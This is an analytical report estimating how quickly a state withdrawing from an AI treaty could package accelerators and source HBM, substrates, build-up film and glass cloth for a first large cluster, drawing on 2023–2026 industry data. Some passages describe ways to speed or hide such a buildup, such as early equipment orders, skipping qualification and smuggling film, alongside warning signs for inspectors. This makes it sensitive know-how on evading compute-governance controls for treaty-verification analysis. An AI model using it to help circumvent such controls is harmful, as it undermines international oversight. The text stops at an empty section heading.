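The table below lists analysts' estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of each year. Its last column uses the midpoint of each range, and about 130,000 for 2026.

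| Year-end | Wafers a month | Average capacity added each month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 1,900 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 2,700 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–140,000 | 5,000 |

The 2026 forecasts differ widely. Epoch AI uses 90,000 to 110,000, while TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gives 120,000 to 140,000, plus 50,000 to 60,000 of new capacity at TSMC's partners. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), from the newsletter AsiaAI.FYI, puts the year-end figure at about 130,000 and reports a plan for 260,000 by 2028. In 2024, TSMC itself forecast growth of more than 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2026. By May 2026 it expected more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, which would multiply capacity almost nineteenfold.

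A state that started with no packaging capacity but could add it as fast as TSMC did in 2024 would process the first cluster's 8,900 packaging wafers in about three months. At a tenth of that pace, it would need a little over nine months. The time only about triples because a growing line processes most of its wafers toward the end of the period.

TSMC, however, had advantages that a withdrawing state might not share. It had been running CoWoS lines for more than a decade when demand rose sharply. In June 2023 it announced the opening of a packaging plant in Zhunan, Taiwan, with clean-room space for perhaps a million wafers a year across several packaging methods. Patel and colleagues observed that the plant was far from fully equipped, so some of the growth after 2023 could come from moving machines into an existing building. The annual figures also don't show how long TSMC had waited for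 those machines.

### Machines, plants and the first line

By October 2026, equipment lead times had reached eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. In July, Chen (2026) had reported lead times of at least seven to nine months in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. If a state had no suitable machines and ordered them at clock zero, nothing could enter the line before month eight. Packaging and testing would take another eight weeks, so no accelerator could come out before about month 10, even if installation took no time.

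These lead times come from a boom in which TSMC's demand for equipment rose 90 percent between the end of 2025 and July 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026). A withdrawing state might face a shorter queue if an agreement had reduced demand. After a long ban, though, the equipment makers might have closed their production lines. Governments still in the agreement could also bar sales to the state, which would then have to build or adapt its own machines.

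Buildings take longer to get ready than machines. According to TrendForce, Jun He, who runs advanced packaging at TSMC, said in 2024 that the company could build a packaging plant in two years or less, down from three to five. A state would save most of that time by using an existing clean room, if it had one large enough.

The machines must then be installed and tested. TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (2025) reports that by December 2025 TSMC had begun installing equipment in one section of its plant in Chiayi, Taiwan, with production expected to start in 2026. Another section was to receive its machines in 2026 and reach mass production in 2027, after archaeological remains on the site delayed construction.

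TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Speeds Advanced Packaging Ramp to Three Quarters, Stresses Local Equipment* (2025) cites a 2025 statement by He that TSMC sometimes had to bring packaging to peak capacity within three quarters. A news report posted on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum, adds that this is 30 percent less time than before. TSMC learned to ramp up this quickly over three years of making AI chips, so going from zero to peak in nine months is a demanding target for a newcomer.

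The following estimates use that target anyway. The state orders its machines at clock zero, receives them eight months later and starts production at once. Output rises steadily to its peak over the next nine months. The state has all the dies, memory and substrates it needs, and the first cluster takes 8,900 packaging wafers.

| Peak capacity, wafers a month | Month in which 100,000 accelerators are ready |
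| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 23 |
| 3,000 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 14 |

Reaching 10,000 wafers a month would require adding capacity at a little over half of TSMC's 2024 pace, while reaching 3,000 would require less than a fifth of that pace. Ordering the machines eight months before clock zero would bring each date forward by most of those eight months, which saves more time than raising the peak from 3,000 to 10,000. A state planning to withdraw would therefore have a strong reason to order early, so unusual orders for packaging equipment would be an important warning sign for the other parties.

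### Phone packaging lines and other substitutes

A state might avoid some of the wait by converting the lines that package its phone processors. Many phone processors use fan-out packaging, which spreads a chip's connections through thin wiring layers without a silicon interposer. Fan-out lines had spare capacity in 2023, and Patel and colleagues noted that TSMC could use some of it for CoWoS. Fan-out packaging and CoWoS share equipment for depositing and plating metal, placing dies, molding, grinding and forming wiring layers.

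This covers much of the CoWoS sequence, but a line also needs every other machine. A state that owned nine-tenths of the equipment would still wait about eight months for the rest. But buying a few missing machines in advance would be much easier than buying a whole line. The state could make interposers in one of its fabs, since they need no transistors. Because the first cluster requires so few packaging wafers, converting a small part of a large fan-out operation might be enough. Inspectors who count only CoWoS lines could therefore overestimate how long a state would need to package its first accelerators. A state whose phone processors use simpler packages wouldn't have the option of converting a fan-out operation.

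CoWoS-R is probably the easiest version for a fan-out plant to adopt, because its interposer consists of wiring layers similar to those in fan-out packages. It may not suit the largest accelerators. Patel and colleagues believe AMD designed its MI300 for CoWoS-R and then had to change to CoWoS-S because of warping and heat problems.

Other companies can do parts of the work too. TSMC has sent CoWoS jobs to the packaging contractors ASE and Amkor, and Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200 accelerators for China. In *Foundry 2.0*, Zeng (2026) expects continuing shortages at TSMC to bring more orders to ASE. A state with such a contractor on its territory would already have trained staff and some of the machines. Without one, it would have to persuade a foreign company to package its dies, and other governments could forbid that.

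Intel's EMIB is the most established alternative. It connects neighboring dies through small silicon bridges inside the substrate, so it needs no large interposer. Amazon is adopting it for Trainium and Google for its TPU, to different degrees, according to Chiam and colleagues. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Feynman AI Chip Poised to Break the CoWoS Size Barrier* mentions reports that Nvidia is testing a version of it. Designers can evidently move away from CoWoS, but these companies are turning to a supplier that has already developed the method. A state starting from nothing would still need precise bonding machines, as well as substrates that are harder to make.

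TSMC is also developing a method that replaces round wafers with large rectangular panels. It plans pilot production for mid-2027, but full production may not start until 2028 or 2029, so a state that leaves the treaty in the next few years couldn't rely on this method.

The state could also do without HBM. Graphics cards for gaming use cheaper memory on the circuit board, and their processors don't need an interposer. A repurposed fab could make similar chips for ordinary packaging lines months earlier. Each chip would be much less useful for training, because an HBM stack has 1,024 data connections, 16 times as many as a standard DDR5 memory module. If its packaging machines were most of a year away, a state with plenty of logic wafers might still build its first cluster from a larger number of these chips, even though they would spend much of their time idle.

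## What factory conversions show about high-bandwidth memory

A repurposed logic fab can't make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers and phones, which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. A transistor opens to let the charge in or out, then shuts to trap it, as SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall* explains. A logic fab has no process for packing billions of these capacitors onto a die, so the state needs a separate memory factory, imports or a stockpile. The best evidence on how long a factory would take comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make nearly all HBM and have spent several years converting ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM.

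### How HBM is made

Production starts with DRAM wafers whose dies leave room for through-silicon vias, which are copper-filled holes like those in an interposer. Every die except the top one needs these vias to pass power and signals up the stack. *HBM*, by the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, reports about 19 materials steps beyond the roughly 700 in ordinary DRAM.

Other machines then glue each wafer to a carrier for support and grind it down. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars*, dies in a tall stack can be as thin as 40 micrometers. That is less than half the thickness of a finished interposer. The manufacturer then cuts the wafers and bonds the dies on top of one another. Some manufacturers fill the gaps between dies with a molded resin, which TrendForce says conducts heat about twice as well as the film that others use.

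The base die, at the bottom of the stack, manages the traffic between the stack and the accelerator. Memory makers are turning to logic foundries for this part in HBM4, the newest generation. This is the only layer that a repurposed fab might be able to supply. The manufacturer tests the finished stack, and the customer has to approve each new product before buying it in volume.

| Stage | Time |
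| --- | --- |
| Ordinary DRAM, from wafer start to packaged chip | 4–5 months |
| Extra time for HBM, including vias, stacking and tests | 1.5–2 months |
| Packaging and testing the accelerator | about 2 months |
| Customer approval of a new HBM product | about 6 months |

Finer breakdowns are hard to find. Wu (2024), in *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*, reports that HBM takes more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging. That is 1.5 to 2 months longer than DDR5, the standard memory in PCs and servers. The difference implies a little over four months for DDR5, while a contributor to the SemiWiki forum assumes five.

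Excluding customer approval, the stages add up to between 7.5 and nine months from the first memory wafer to the first accelerator. Epoch AI allows only five months for this when it projects chip production from memory capacity. Accelerator packaging takes about two of those months, which leaves three for making the DRAM, stacking it and testing the stacks. Wu's figure may already include accelerator packaging, which would narrow the gap, but five months still looks short for a new line. The allowance matters most when capacity is growing fast. Together with the choice to treat capacity estimates as year-end figures, it cut Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese-made HBM by three quarters.

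Even a state with working HBM lines has to start the memory wafers roughly two or three months before the logic wafers if both are to be ready for packaging at the same time. A logic wafer is ready about four months after it enters the fab, while an HBM stack takes 5.5 to seven months.

### Converting a DRAM line

A DRAM fab already has most of what it needs to make HBM. The main bottleneck in converting it is the equipment for making vias, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*. The fab also needs grinders, bonding machines and inspection tools that can find tiny faults between layers. Some of this equipment is similar to what a packaging plant uses for interposers, so a state building both lines would have to divide machines, and the engineers who can run them, between the two.

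In August 2023, TrendForce's *Suppliers Amp Up Production, HBM Bit Supply Projected to Soar by 105%* estimated that delivering and testing the equipment for a through-silicon via line takes nine to 12 months. The three suppliers were already expanding, and TrendForce expected most of the new capacity by the second quarter of 2024.

It forecast that HBM supply, measured in bits, would grow 105 percent in 2024. Seven months later, Wu expected growth of about 260 percent. By the end of 2024, the industry planned to use around 250,000 wafers a month for HBM, or 14 percent of its DRAM capacity, nearly all of it at Samsung and SK Hynix. Companies that already make HBM can evidently expand production very quickly by making less of other kinds of memory.

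The memory makers have also put new equipment into other buildings, with very different results:

| Site | Starting point | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SK Hynix M15X, South Korea | New clean room beside an existing HBM site | DRAM production for HBM4 | About 4 months |
| Micron, Tainan, Taiwan | Former display factory | Wafer testing | 6.5 months |
| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan | Another chipmaker's plant with a clean room | Substantial DRAM output | 16–21 months (planned) |

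SK Hynix spent two years on construction at M15X before it brought in the first equipment in October 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Conference Call] SK Hynix "M15X Opens Ahead of Schedule* (2025). Borecraft's *Two gas-room fires in twelve days at SK Hynix’s HBM fab* reports that commercial production began in February 2026. The planned initial output was about 10,000 wafers a month. SK Hynix was copying a process it already ran, and its neighboring M15 plant had via lines.

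The display factory shows how fast a company can refit a building to test wafers, which is a simpler job than making them. 台灣大紀元's *美光台南晶圓廠啟用 改造友達舊廠6.5個月* (2026) reports that Micron finished the conversion in six and a half months.

The Tongluo plant is the closest match for a state that has logic fabs and no DRAM. Micron took over the site from the Taiwanese contract chipmaker PSMC in March 2026 and planned to start refitting the clean room that month (Micron, 2026). The plant was not making memory in high volume before the sale. Bloomberg's *Micron to Buy Taiwan Chip Fabrication Site for $1.8 Billion* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the target for meaningful DRAM output. The DRAM wafers would still need stacking and testing to become HBM.

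Building a new site takes even longer. SK Hynix plans to break ground on its Y2 fab in July 2027 and open the clean room in June 2029. Notebookcheck points out that the company can start installing equipment only after the clean room opens.

### Yield and the cost in ordinary memory

Stacking multiplies the effect of small faults. If each added layer has a 99 percent chance of working, 92 percent of eight-layer stacks and 89 percent of 12-layer stacks work. At 95 percent per layer, those shares fall to 66 percent for eight layers and 54 percent for 12. A newcomer would have good reason to begin with short stacks.

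Experienced companies also struggled to make HBM. TrendForce's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024) put HBM yields at only 50 to 60 percent that year, when SK Hynix had been making HBM for about a decade. Memory makers seldom publish their yields, so it is hard to tell how fast they have risen since. Each taller or newer stack has its own learning curve, and a later TrendForce analysis in I-Connect007 described the one for 12-layer HBM3E as steep.

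HBM takes a lot of DRAM wafer capacity because its dies are larger and its yields are low. In December 2025, Micron said that a gigabyte of HBM3E takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of DDR5, according to MTS's *HBM packaging is the bottleneck*. Wu's 2024 figures, with dies 35 to 45 percent larger and yields 20 to 30 percent lower, imply a ratio closer to two. Part of the difference may be because Micron's figure is for a newer product.

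The first cluster needs about a million stacks of 24 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis gives the density of SK Hynix's HBM3 as 0.16 gigabits per square millimeter, and a wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters. With a yield of 55 percent, the number of DRAM wafers is

**(1,000,000 × 24 × 8) / (0.16 × 70,700 × 0.55) ≈ 31,000**

This is more than four times the number of logic wafers. The estimate ignores waste at the wafer's edge, which would raise it, but newer, denser memory would lower it. The HBM industry of late 2024 could have processed that many wafers in under four days, and a line the size of M15X at its opening would need about three months. A government in a hurry would probably accept the loss of DDR5, which at Micron's ratio would be 72 million gigabytes, enough for more than two million PCs with 32 gigabytes each.

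### Customer approval

Before an accelerator maker buys a new kind of HBM, it tests whether the stacks work with its own chips at full speed and temperature. TrendForce's *Manufacturers Anticipate Completion of NVIDIA’s HBM3e Verification by 1Q24* (2023) estimates that this takes two quarters. Micron sent Nvidia its eight-layer HBM3E samples at the end of July 2023, SK Hynix in mid-August and Samsung in early October.

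On the usual schedule, Samsung would have finished around April 2024, but its 12-layer version was still in validation in the second half of that year. SK Hynix and Micron, which TrendForce reported were making faster progress, expected to finish by the end of 2024. Samsung planned slightly more HBM capacity than SK Hynix for the end of 2024, yet in March SK Hynix held over 90 percent of the market for HBM3, the mainstream product at the time. An observer who counted only via lines would have overestimated how much memory Samsung could sell to accelerator makers.

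Approval can also carry over to a new building. Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity* says Samsung is making one planned fab an exact copy of another to skip requalification.

A state could use memory that a cautious customer would reject, and start packaging as soon as the first stacks worked. This would save months of paperwork and endurance tests, but a real fault would appear only in finished accelerators. With eight stacks per accelerator, even a 2 percent failure rate among stacks would ruin about 15 percent of the packages.

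### The shortage of 2026

Demand for AI chips caused a DRAM shortage in 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites a Counterpoint Research figure of just under $200 billion for global DRAM revenue in the third quarter, up 369 percent from a year earlier. Shipments measured in bits rose only about 4 percent, so the average price per bit rose to about four and a half times its level a year earlier. Phone and PC shipments fell by around 20 percent, and suppliers expected supply to remain tight into 2028.

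Large AI and cloud companies are responding by signing supply contracts that last three to five years, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026). *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent over the next two to three quarters. This forecast is hard to reconcile with the small rise in total shipments, unless it mainly describes the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts.

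A government could afford the memory for one cluster, but it would have more trouble finding a company free to deliver it. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027. At that price, a million 24-gigabyte stacks would cost between $580 million and $1.06 billion, a small part of the price of the cluster.

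High prices don't guarantee more HBM. Some suppliers moved capacity back to DDR5, the ordinary memory, as it became more profitable, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. A state that controlled a memory maker could forbid that shift.

Nvidia is considering less memory per chip. It originally planned a terabyte of HBM for each Rubin Ultra, an accelerator due in 2027. *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026) reports that some of the versions it has since tested have only 192 or 256 gigabytes, less than the 288 in the current Rubin. By September, Nvidia was reportedly moving from 12-layer to eight-layer stacks (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*). TrendForce attributes the tests to the expected DRAM shortage in 2027 and doubts about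 the approval and yield of 12-layer HBM4E. It forecasts that HBM shipments will grow by 50 to 60 percent in 2027 and still fall short of demand (quoted in 财联社, 2026, *英伟达据称测试降配版Rubin Ultra GPU，HBM短缺下芯片厂商如何破局？*).

A withdrawing state could make the same trade. A model that fills the memory of 100 accelerators with 288 gigabytes each would need 150 with 192 gigabytes each. A cluster of 100,000 has plenty of memory in total, but spreading the model across more chips means they have to exchange more data.

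The queue might be much shorter after a treaty, as with packaging machines, so the shortage is better evidence of how slowly supply responds than of how long the queue would be. Prices more than quadrupled, but output barely changed because the fabs were already full and new ones take years to build.

### Graphics memory and phone memory

HBM is fast mainly because each stack has many data connections, and HBM4 doubles their number to 2,048. In *Total Recall*, Naji reports that one HBM3E stack delivers 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes a second, compared with 50 to 100 gigabytes a second for a DDR5 module. GDDR, the memory on gaming graphics cards, uses fewer connections and runs each one faster. An old GDDR5 chip with 32 connections reached 28 gigabytes a second, and a card carries several chips.

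Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 uses the newer GDDR7 memory and reaches 1.6 terabytes a second, a fifth of the B300's eight. Its peak speed in four-bit arithmetic is 2 × 10^15 operations a second, against the B300's 13.5 × 10^15. The card can therefore perform 1,250 operations for every byte it can read, and the B300 about 1,700. Memory bandwidth limits the card no more than it limits the B300, but it takes almost seven cards to match one B300's arithmetic speed. Each card needs space in a server and a connection to the network.

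If the state instead put GDDR7 beside a logic die as powerful as the B300's, the die would often sit idle waiting for data. This would slow training less than text generation, because training reads a part of the model once and applies it to many pieces of text. But other training steps, such as updating the model's weights, do little arithmetic per byte and would slow down almost in proportion to the loss of bandwidth.

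LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, is slower per connection than GDDR. Designers can compensate by using many chips, and Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which probably uses this type of memory, also reaches 1.6 terabytes a second. A country that makes phone processors probably has a supply of LPDDR to go with them, and an AI treaty would be unlikely to restrict it. At 128 gigabytes each, 100,000 accelerators would use as much memory as 1.6 million phones with eight gigabytes each. Even that much might be hard to get in a shortage like the one in 2026, when, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia adjusts Vera CPU design to address memory supply shortfalls*, Nvidia had to cut the LPDDR in its Vera Rubin modules too.

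A DRAM fab can switch to making GDDR or LPDDR without tools for through-silicon vias or stacking. If it already has the design, it mostly just has to start different wafers, and the new chips arrive about five months later.

### From commercial conversion to an emergency program

The conversion times give a rough date for a state's first accelerator. The estimates below assume that finished logic dies and a packaging line are ready, that equipment makers deliver to the state, and that the state skips customer approval.

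| Memory position at clock zero | First accelerator, in months after clock zero |
| --- | --- |
| HBM stacks in stock | 2 |
| Working HBM line, first wafers started at clock zero | 7.5–9 |
| DRAM fab, HBM equipment ordered at clock zero | 13–21 |
| Clean room without DRAM equipment | 20–25 |

The low figure in the third row applies if the fab processes wafers as far as it can while it waits for the machines, and the high figure applies if it starts wafers only once the whole line works. The last row uses Micron's schedule for Tongluo and adds stacking and packaging.

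A government could beat some of the commercial conversion times. It can give up ordinary DRAM production without worrying about lost profits, accept yields that would bankrupt a company, and settle for older eight-layer stacks. It can also order the via equipment before it withdraws from the treaty.

But every company in these cases had made DRAM for decades and could buy from all the leading equipment makers. Epoch AI lists Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron as the main suppliers of machines for filling vias, so the United States and Japan could block most sales to a state that had left the treaty. At Tongluo, Micron is bringing in a DRAM process that already works elsewhere. A state without a memory maker would first have to develop or obtain such a process, so it would probably need more than 25 months.

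## What past shortages show about substrates and build-up film

Whatever memory a state uses, each package needs a substrate to connect it to the server's circuit board. Processors for PCs and ordinary servers need substrates too, so the substrate industry would probably survive a treaty that shut down HBM and CoWoS lines. But two of its materials each come almost entirely from a single Japanese company. Ajinomoto has more than 95 percent of the market for build-up film, according to TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026). Nittobo makes roughly 90 percent of T-glass, a glass cloth that keeps large substrates flat, according to Tom's Hardware. Chipmakers ran short of substrates from about 2020 to 2022 and of T-glass from 2025 on.

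### How a substrate is built

Manufacturers start a substrate with its core, a stiff sheet of resin with woven glass inside. They drill holes through it and plate the holes with copper to connect the two sides. Then they press build-up film onto both faces, bake it, burn tiny holes in it with a laser, and plate copper into the holes and along fine lines on the surface. Each round of these film steps adds one layer of wiring to each side. A substrate with 14 layers typically has two on the core and six on each side, so it goes through six rounds, and a fault in the last one can waste all the earlier work.

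Accelerators need far more build-up film than other chips do. The sizes below come from *味の素の価値の最大化* (2026), a presentation by Palliser, an activist investor that holds a stake in Ajinomoto and wants it to raise its film prices by more than 30 percent.

| Chip | Substrate, mm | Layers | Area × layers, PC processor = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel PC processor | 42.5 × 37.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Nvidia Hopper | 55 × 55 | 12 | 2.3 |
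| Nvidia Blackwell | 80 × 75 | 14 | 5.3 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 155 × 75 | 18 | 13 |

A phone processor's package is only about 15 millimeters on a side, so Blackwell's substrate covers more than 25 times the area.

A larger substrate with more layers has more places for a defect. Palliser puts the yield of such substrates at about 80 percent. If Blackwell's substrate has that yield and defects occur at random, the same factory would have a yield of 96 percent for a PC substrate and 57 percent for Rubin Ultra's.

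Heat also causes losses. Copper and resin expand several times as much as silicon, so a package bends in the soldering oven, and on a wide package the edges can move far enough to spoil the joints. T-glass limits the bending because it expands by only 2.8 parts per million per degree, about as little as silicon. Nittobo plans a version that expands by 2.0 parts per million per degree, due in 2028 at the earliest, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026).

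### The substrate shortage of 2020 to 2022

During the pandemic, people bought more PCs and gaming cards and used more cloud services, all of which need these substrates. By September 2021 substrates had become a bottleneck for AMD and Nvidia, a Bain & Co. partner told Fortune (2021). Shares in Nan Ya, a Taiwanese substrate maker, had risen about thirteenfold in three years.

Factories that turn Ajinomoto's film into substrates were probably scarcer than the film itself, although people often describe this as a film shortage. According to Palliser, revenue at the business that sells the film rose from ¥45 billion in the year to March 2021 to ¥61 billion the next year and ¥70 billion the year after. Higher prices and a weaker yen may explain some of the growth, but a company that increases its sales by more than half in two years has probably not hit a hard limit on output.

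The shortage eased largely because demand fell when the PC boom ended in 2022. In the year to March 2024, revenue from the film business fell back to ¥61 billion. Ajinomoto's new plant in Gunma, north of Tokyo, started only in 2025, too late to help. *ABF Remains a Critical Failure Point for IC Packaging Supply Chain* (Fleischer, 2024) still described the film as a potential bottleneck in July 2024. Such a warning is not evidence of an actual shortage, because a near-monopoly is a risk even when there is plenty of material.

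The cost of expansion also points to the factories. Ajinomoto planned to spend at least ¥25 billion by 2030 to raise its film capacity by half, according to TrendForce's *Japanese Firm Ajinomoto to Invest JPY 25 Billion by 2030* (2025). Ibiden, a leading Japanese substrate maker, plans to spend about ¥500 billion, twenty times as much, on substrate plants in three years. It announced the plan in February 2026 and expects first production in the fiscal year that begins in April 2027, according to Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Capital Investment for High-Performance IC Package Substrates* (2026). An experienced company with willing suppliers therefore expects to wait 14 to 26 months from announcement to first production.

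### The glass cloth shortage of 2025 and 2026

The second shortage began with a material, T-glass. DIGITIMES reported that in November 2025 Taiwan's substrate makers expected T-glass supply to fall 10 to 20 percent short of demand in 2026. In August 2026, 小島 wrote in *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡､当初の5G向け拡大は目算外れるも､生産能力増強がAI需要で大当たり* that a lack of glass cloth was still slowing the growth of the whole substrate industry.

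Nittobo makes the cloth by melting glass, drawing it into fine threads, twisting them into yarn and weaving the yarn. The slow step in expanding is building new furnaces for the yarn, according to Sean (2026) in *What Does Nittobo Do?*. Nittobo announced an expansion in November 2025. In March 2026, TrendForce expected no new capacity from the company before mid-2027, more than a year and a half after the announcement (*2026 T-Glass Supply Shortages*).

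Nittobo has since raised its capacity targets. In August it aimed to triple capacity in the three years to March 2029, but its president said "even this expansion will not be enough," according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B*. In November it added ¥20 billion of investment to bring capacity to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029 (Li, 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*). Supply was still short then, and Wang (2026), in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens*, expects the gap to last through 2027.

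The largest AI companies suffered least. TrendForce reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's premium cloth for 2026. Apple reportedly sent executives to Japan to negotiate for a share. Makers of storage-drive controllers ran short of substrate material, according to Grimm.

The state of film supply in 2026 is less clear. DIGITIMES's *味之素看好ABF需求至2030年 AI需求引爆擴產不輕言漲價* (2026) reports that Ajinomoto's chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, said in June that existing capacity could meet the demand the company forecast through 2030. But Palliser had reported in March that lead times had doubled, and in August Song (2026) wrote that the film lines were full and that Ajinomoto was giving AI chips priority. Palliser and Ajinomoto both have an interest in their version, since Palliser wants higher prices and Ajinomoto wants customers to see no need for a second supplier.

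The accounts may be compatible, because lines can be full on one shift and still have a lot of room to grow. Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026) reports that Ajinomoto could raise output by moving from one shift a day to several. Ajinomoto's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports that quarterly sales of functional materials, the business that includes the film, were 50 percent higher than a year earlier. On that call, held in August, the company's head of investor relations saw no need for price increases. Ajinomoto does not plan to open its next plant until 2032, though Nakamura has said demand could bring that forward, according to Digital Today.

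Substrate factory capacity is also scarce again. Wang (2026) reports in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* that AI chip designers and cloud companies have reserved capacity through 2028 and are pressing suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030. Some customers are helping to pay for new plants.

### How much one cluster would use

Palliser estimates that the film in a Blackwell accelerator costs less than 0.1 percent of its $30,000 to $40,000 selling price, or under $40. In the middle case, the 100,000-accelerator cluster requires starting 125,000 packages, which would need less than $5 million of film. Ajinomoto sold about $640 million of electronic materials, mainly film, in the year to March 2026. The cluster would use less than 1 percent of a year's output, or about three days' worth.

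The areas in the table give a similar picture. At a substrate yield of 80 percent, the state has to make about 156,000 substrates. One sheet of film for each of the 14 layers comes to

**156,000 × 0.080 m × 0.075 m × 14 ≈ 13,000 square meters**

before trimming, which is less than two soccer fields. The same film would make substrates for roughly 800,000 PC processors, about as many as the world's PC makers need in a day or so.

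The cluster's 8,900 packaging wafers are about 1.5 percent of the 580,000 to 625,000 that Epoch AI estimates were available for accelerators shipped in 2025. If substrates need T-glass cloth in proportion to the size of their interposers, the cluster would use roughly 1.5 percent of a year's cloth at most, and probably less, because other chips use T-glass too. That is far less than the expected 2026 supply shortfall of 10 to 20 percent. A government that could have its orders filled first would get its cloth within days, even during the shortage.

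A sustained buildup needs much more material. A line that processes 10,000 packaging wafers a month would use up to a tenth of Ajinomoto's build-up film output and as much as a fifth of the world's 2025 T-glass production. At that scale, other buyers would notice, and the state could no longer rely on a small stock or a friendly supplier.

### Substitutes and approval

A few other companies make build-up film, including Japan's Sekisui Chemical. Chinese producers cover less than 5 percent of China's needs, according to James (2026, *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*). Palliser says no rival film has approval for the most advanced AI substrates. Customers approve a film separately for each manufacturing process, and switching films can lower yields or force a redesign.

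The film's low price helps explain why Ajinomoto still has almost no competition five years after the first shortage. Saving a few dollars on film isn't worth the risk that a bad substrate will ruin a package with nearly $3,000 of HBM in it. Rivals' small market share therefore isn't good evidence that their films don't work, and a state without access to Ajinomoto's film would have a much stronger reason to try them.

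Cloth has more potential suppliers. Around the end of 2025, Taiwan Glass committed NT$2.25 billion to expand its high-end cloth production, and Nan Ya Plastics formed a partnership with Nittobo, according to CENS. But most of a year of high prices had not produced a second large source by August 2026, when DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026) still described these companies as a second supply chain in the making. It said their new capacity would count only after yields improved and customers approved the cloth.

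It is harder to judge how fast an emergency program could approve a new material. A standard endurance test lasts 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Including the time to make trial substrates and packages, approval might take about four months even if the material passed at the first attempt. A state could skip the endurance test, as it could with HBM, but it would still have to check whether the substrates stay flat during soldering. Smaller substrates stay flat more easily. Hopper's has half the area of Blackwell's, so the state might be able to use ordinary glass cloth for a package of Hopper's size.

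Glass cores would remove the need for cloth by replacing the resin core with a solid sheet of glass. The glass is stiff, very flat and expands about as much as silicon, so SEMI and GNC (2026) consider glass cores a promising answer to warping. In July 2026 they were getting closer to commercial use, but most packages still had organic substrates (Yu (2026), in *JNTC-TOPPAN glass substrate push signals AI packaging supply-chain shift*). A substrate with a glass core still needs insulating film between its wiring layers, so a state that switched to glass cores would still depend on Ajinomoto for film, though it would no longer need Nittobo's cloth.

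### From a shortage to a cutoff

In both shortages, buyers could still trade, and those with the most money or the best contracts got their parts while the others waited. If Japan and its partners refused to sell to a withdrawing state, its money would help it much less, and it would have to rely on existing stocks, domestic production and smuggling. Like the DRAM shortage, these two are therefore better evidence of how long new capacity takes to build than of how much material such a state could get.

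In August 2026, James reported that Ajinomoto had told customers in mainland China it would cut their film supply by 30 percent, after Beijing restricted exports of rare earths. This is the closest case to a deliberate cutoff, but the motive is uncertain because Ajinomoto was also moving film to AI chips at the time. If mainland factories had been using a tenth of the world's film, the remaining 70 percent of their supply would be enough for about nine clusters a year, provided the government diverted all of it from other products. After a total cutoff, domestic producers with a 5 percent share would make only enough for about two-thirds of one cluster a year, and only if their film worked in accelerators.

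Build-up film doesn't keep for long. Its resin is only partly cured, so that it can flow around the copper lines when pressed, and it slowly hardens in storage. Substrate makers keep the film cold and use it within months. A state couldn't stockpile film years before withdrawal and leave it in storage, but a factory that makes PC substrates could hold a larger stock than usual and keep replacing the oldest rolls. Glass cloth and finished substrates keep longer. However, a finished substrate fits only one package design, so the state would have to settle on its accelerator before stockpiling any.

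The film would also be easier to smuggle than most of the other inputs. It is a few hundredths of a millimeter thick, so the 13,000 square meters needed for the cluster would take up less than a cubic meter, not counting the backing sheets. One refrigerated truck could carry it. Export controls on film and cloth might slow a two-year buildup, but other governments shouldn't count on them to stop a first cluster.

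Substrate factories are much harder to hide or smuggle. A state that already makes substrates for PC and server chips has the machines and staff, and would mainly have to deal with the lower yields of a larger design. A state without such a factory might wait 14 to 26 months, as Ibiden expects to, unless it had started building before it withdrew or another country would sell it finished substrates. Getting HBM from a converted DRAM fab would take about as long, so substrates could delay that state's first accelerator as much as memory does.

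## What engineering measurements show about testing and yield

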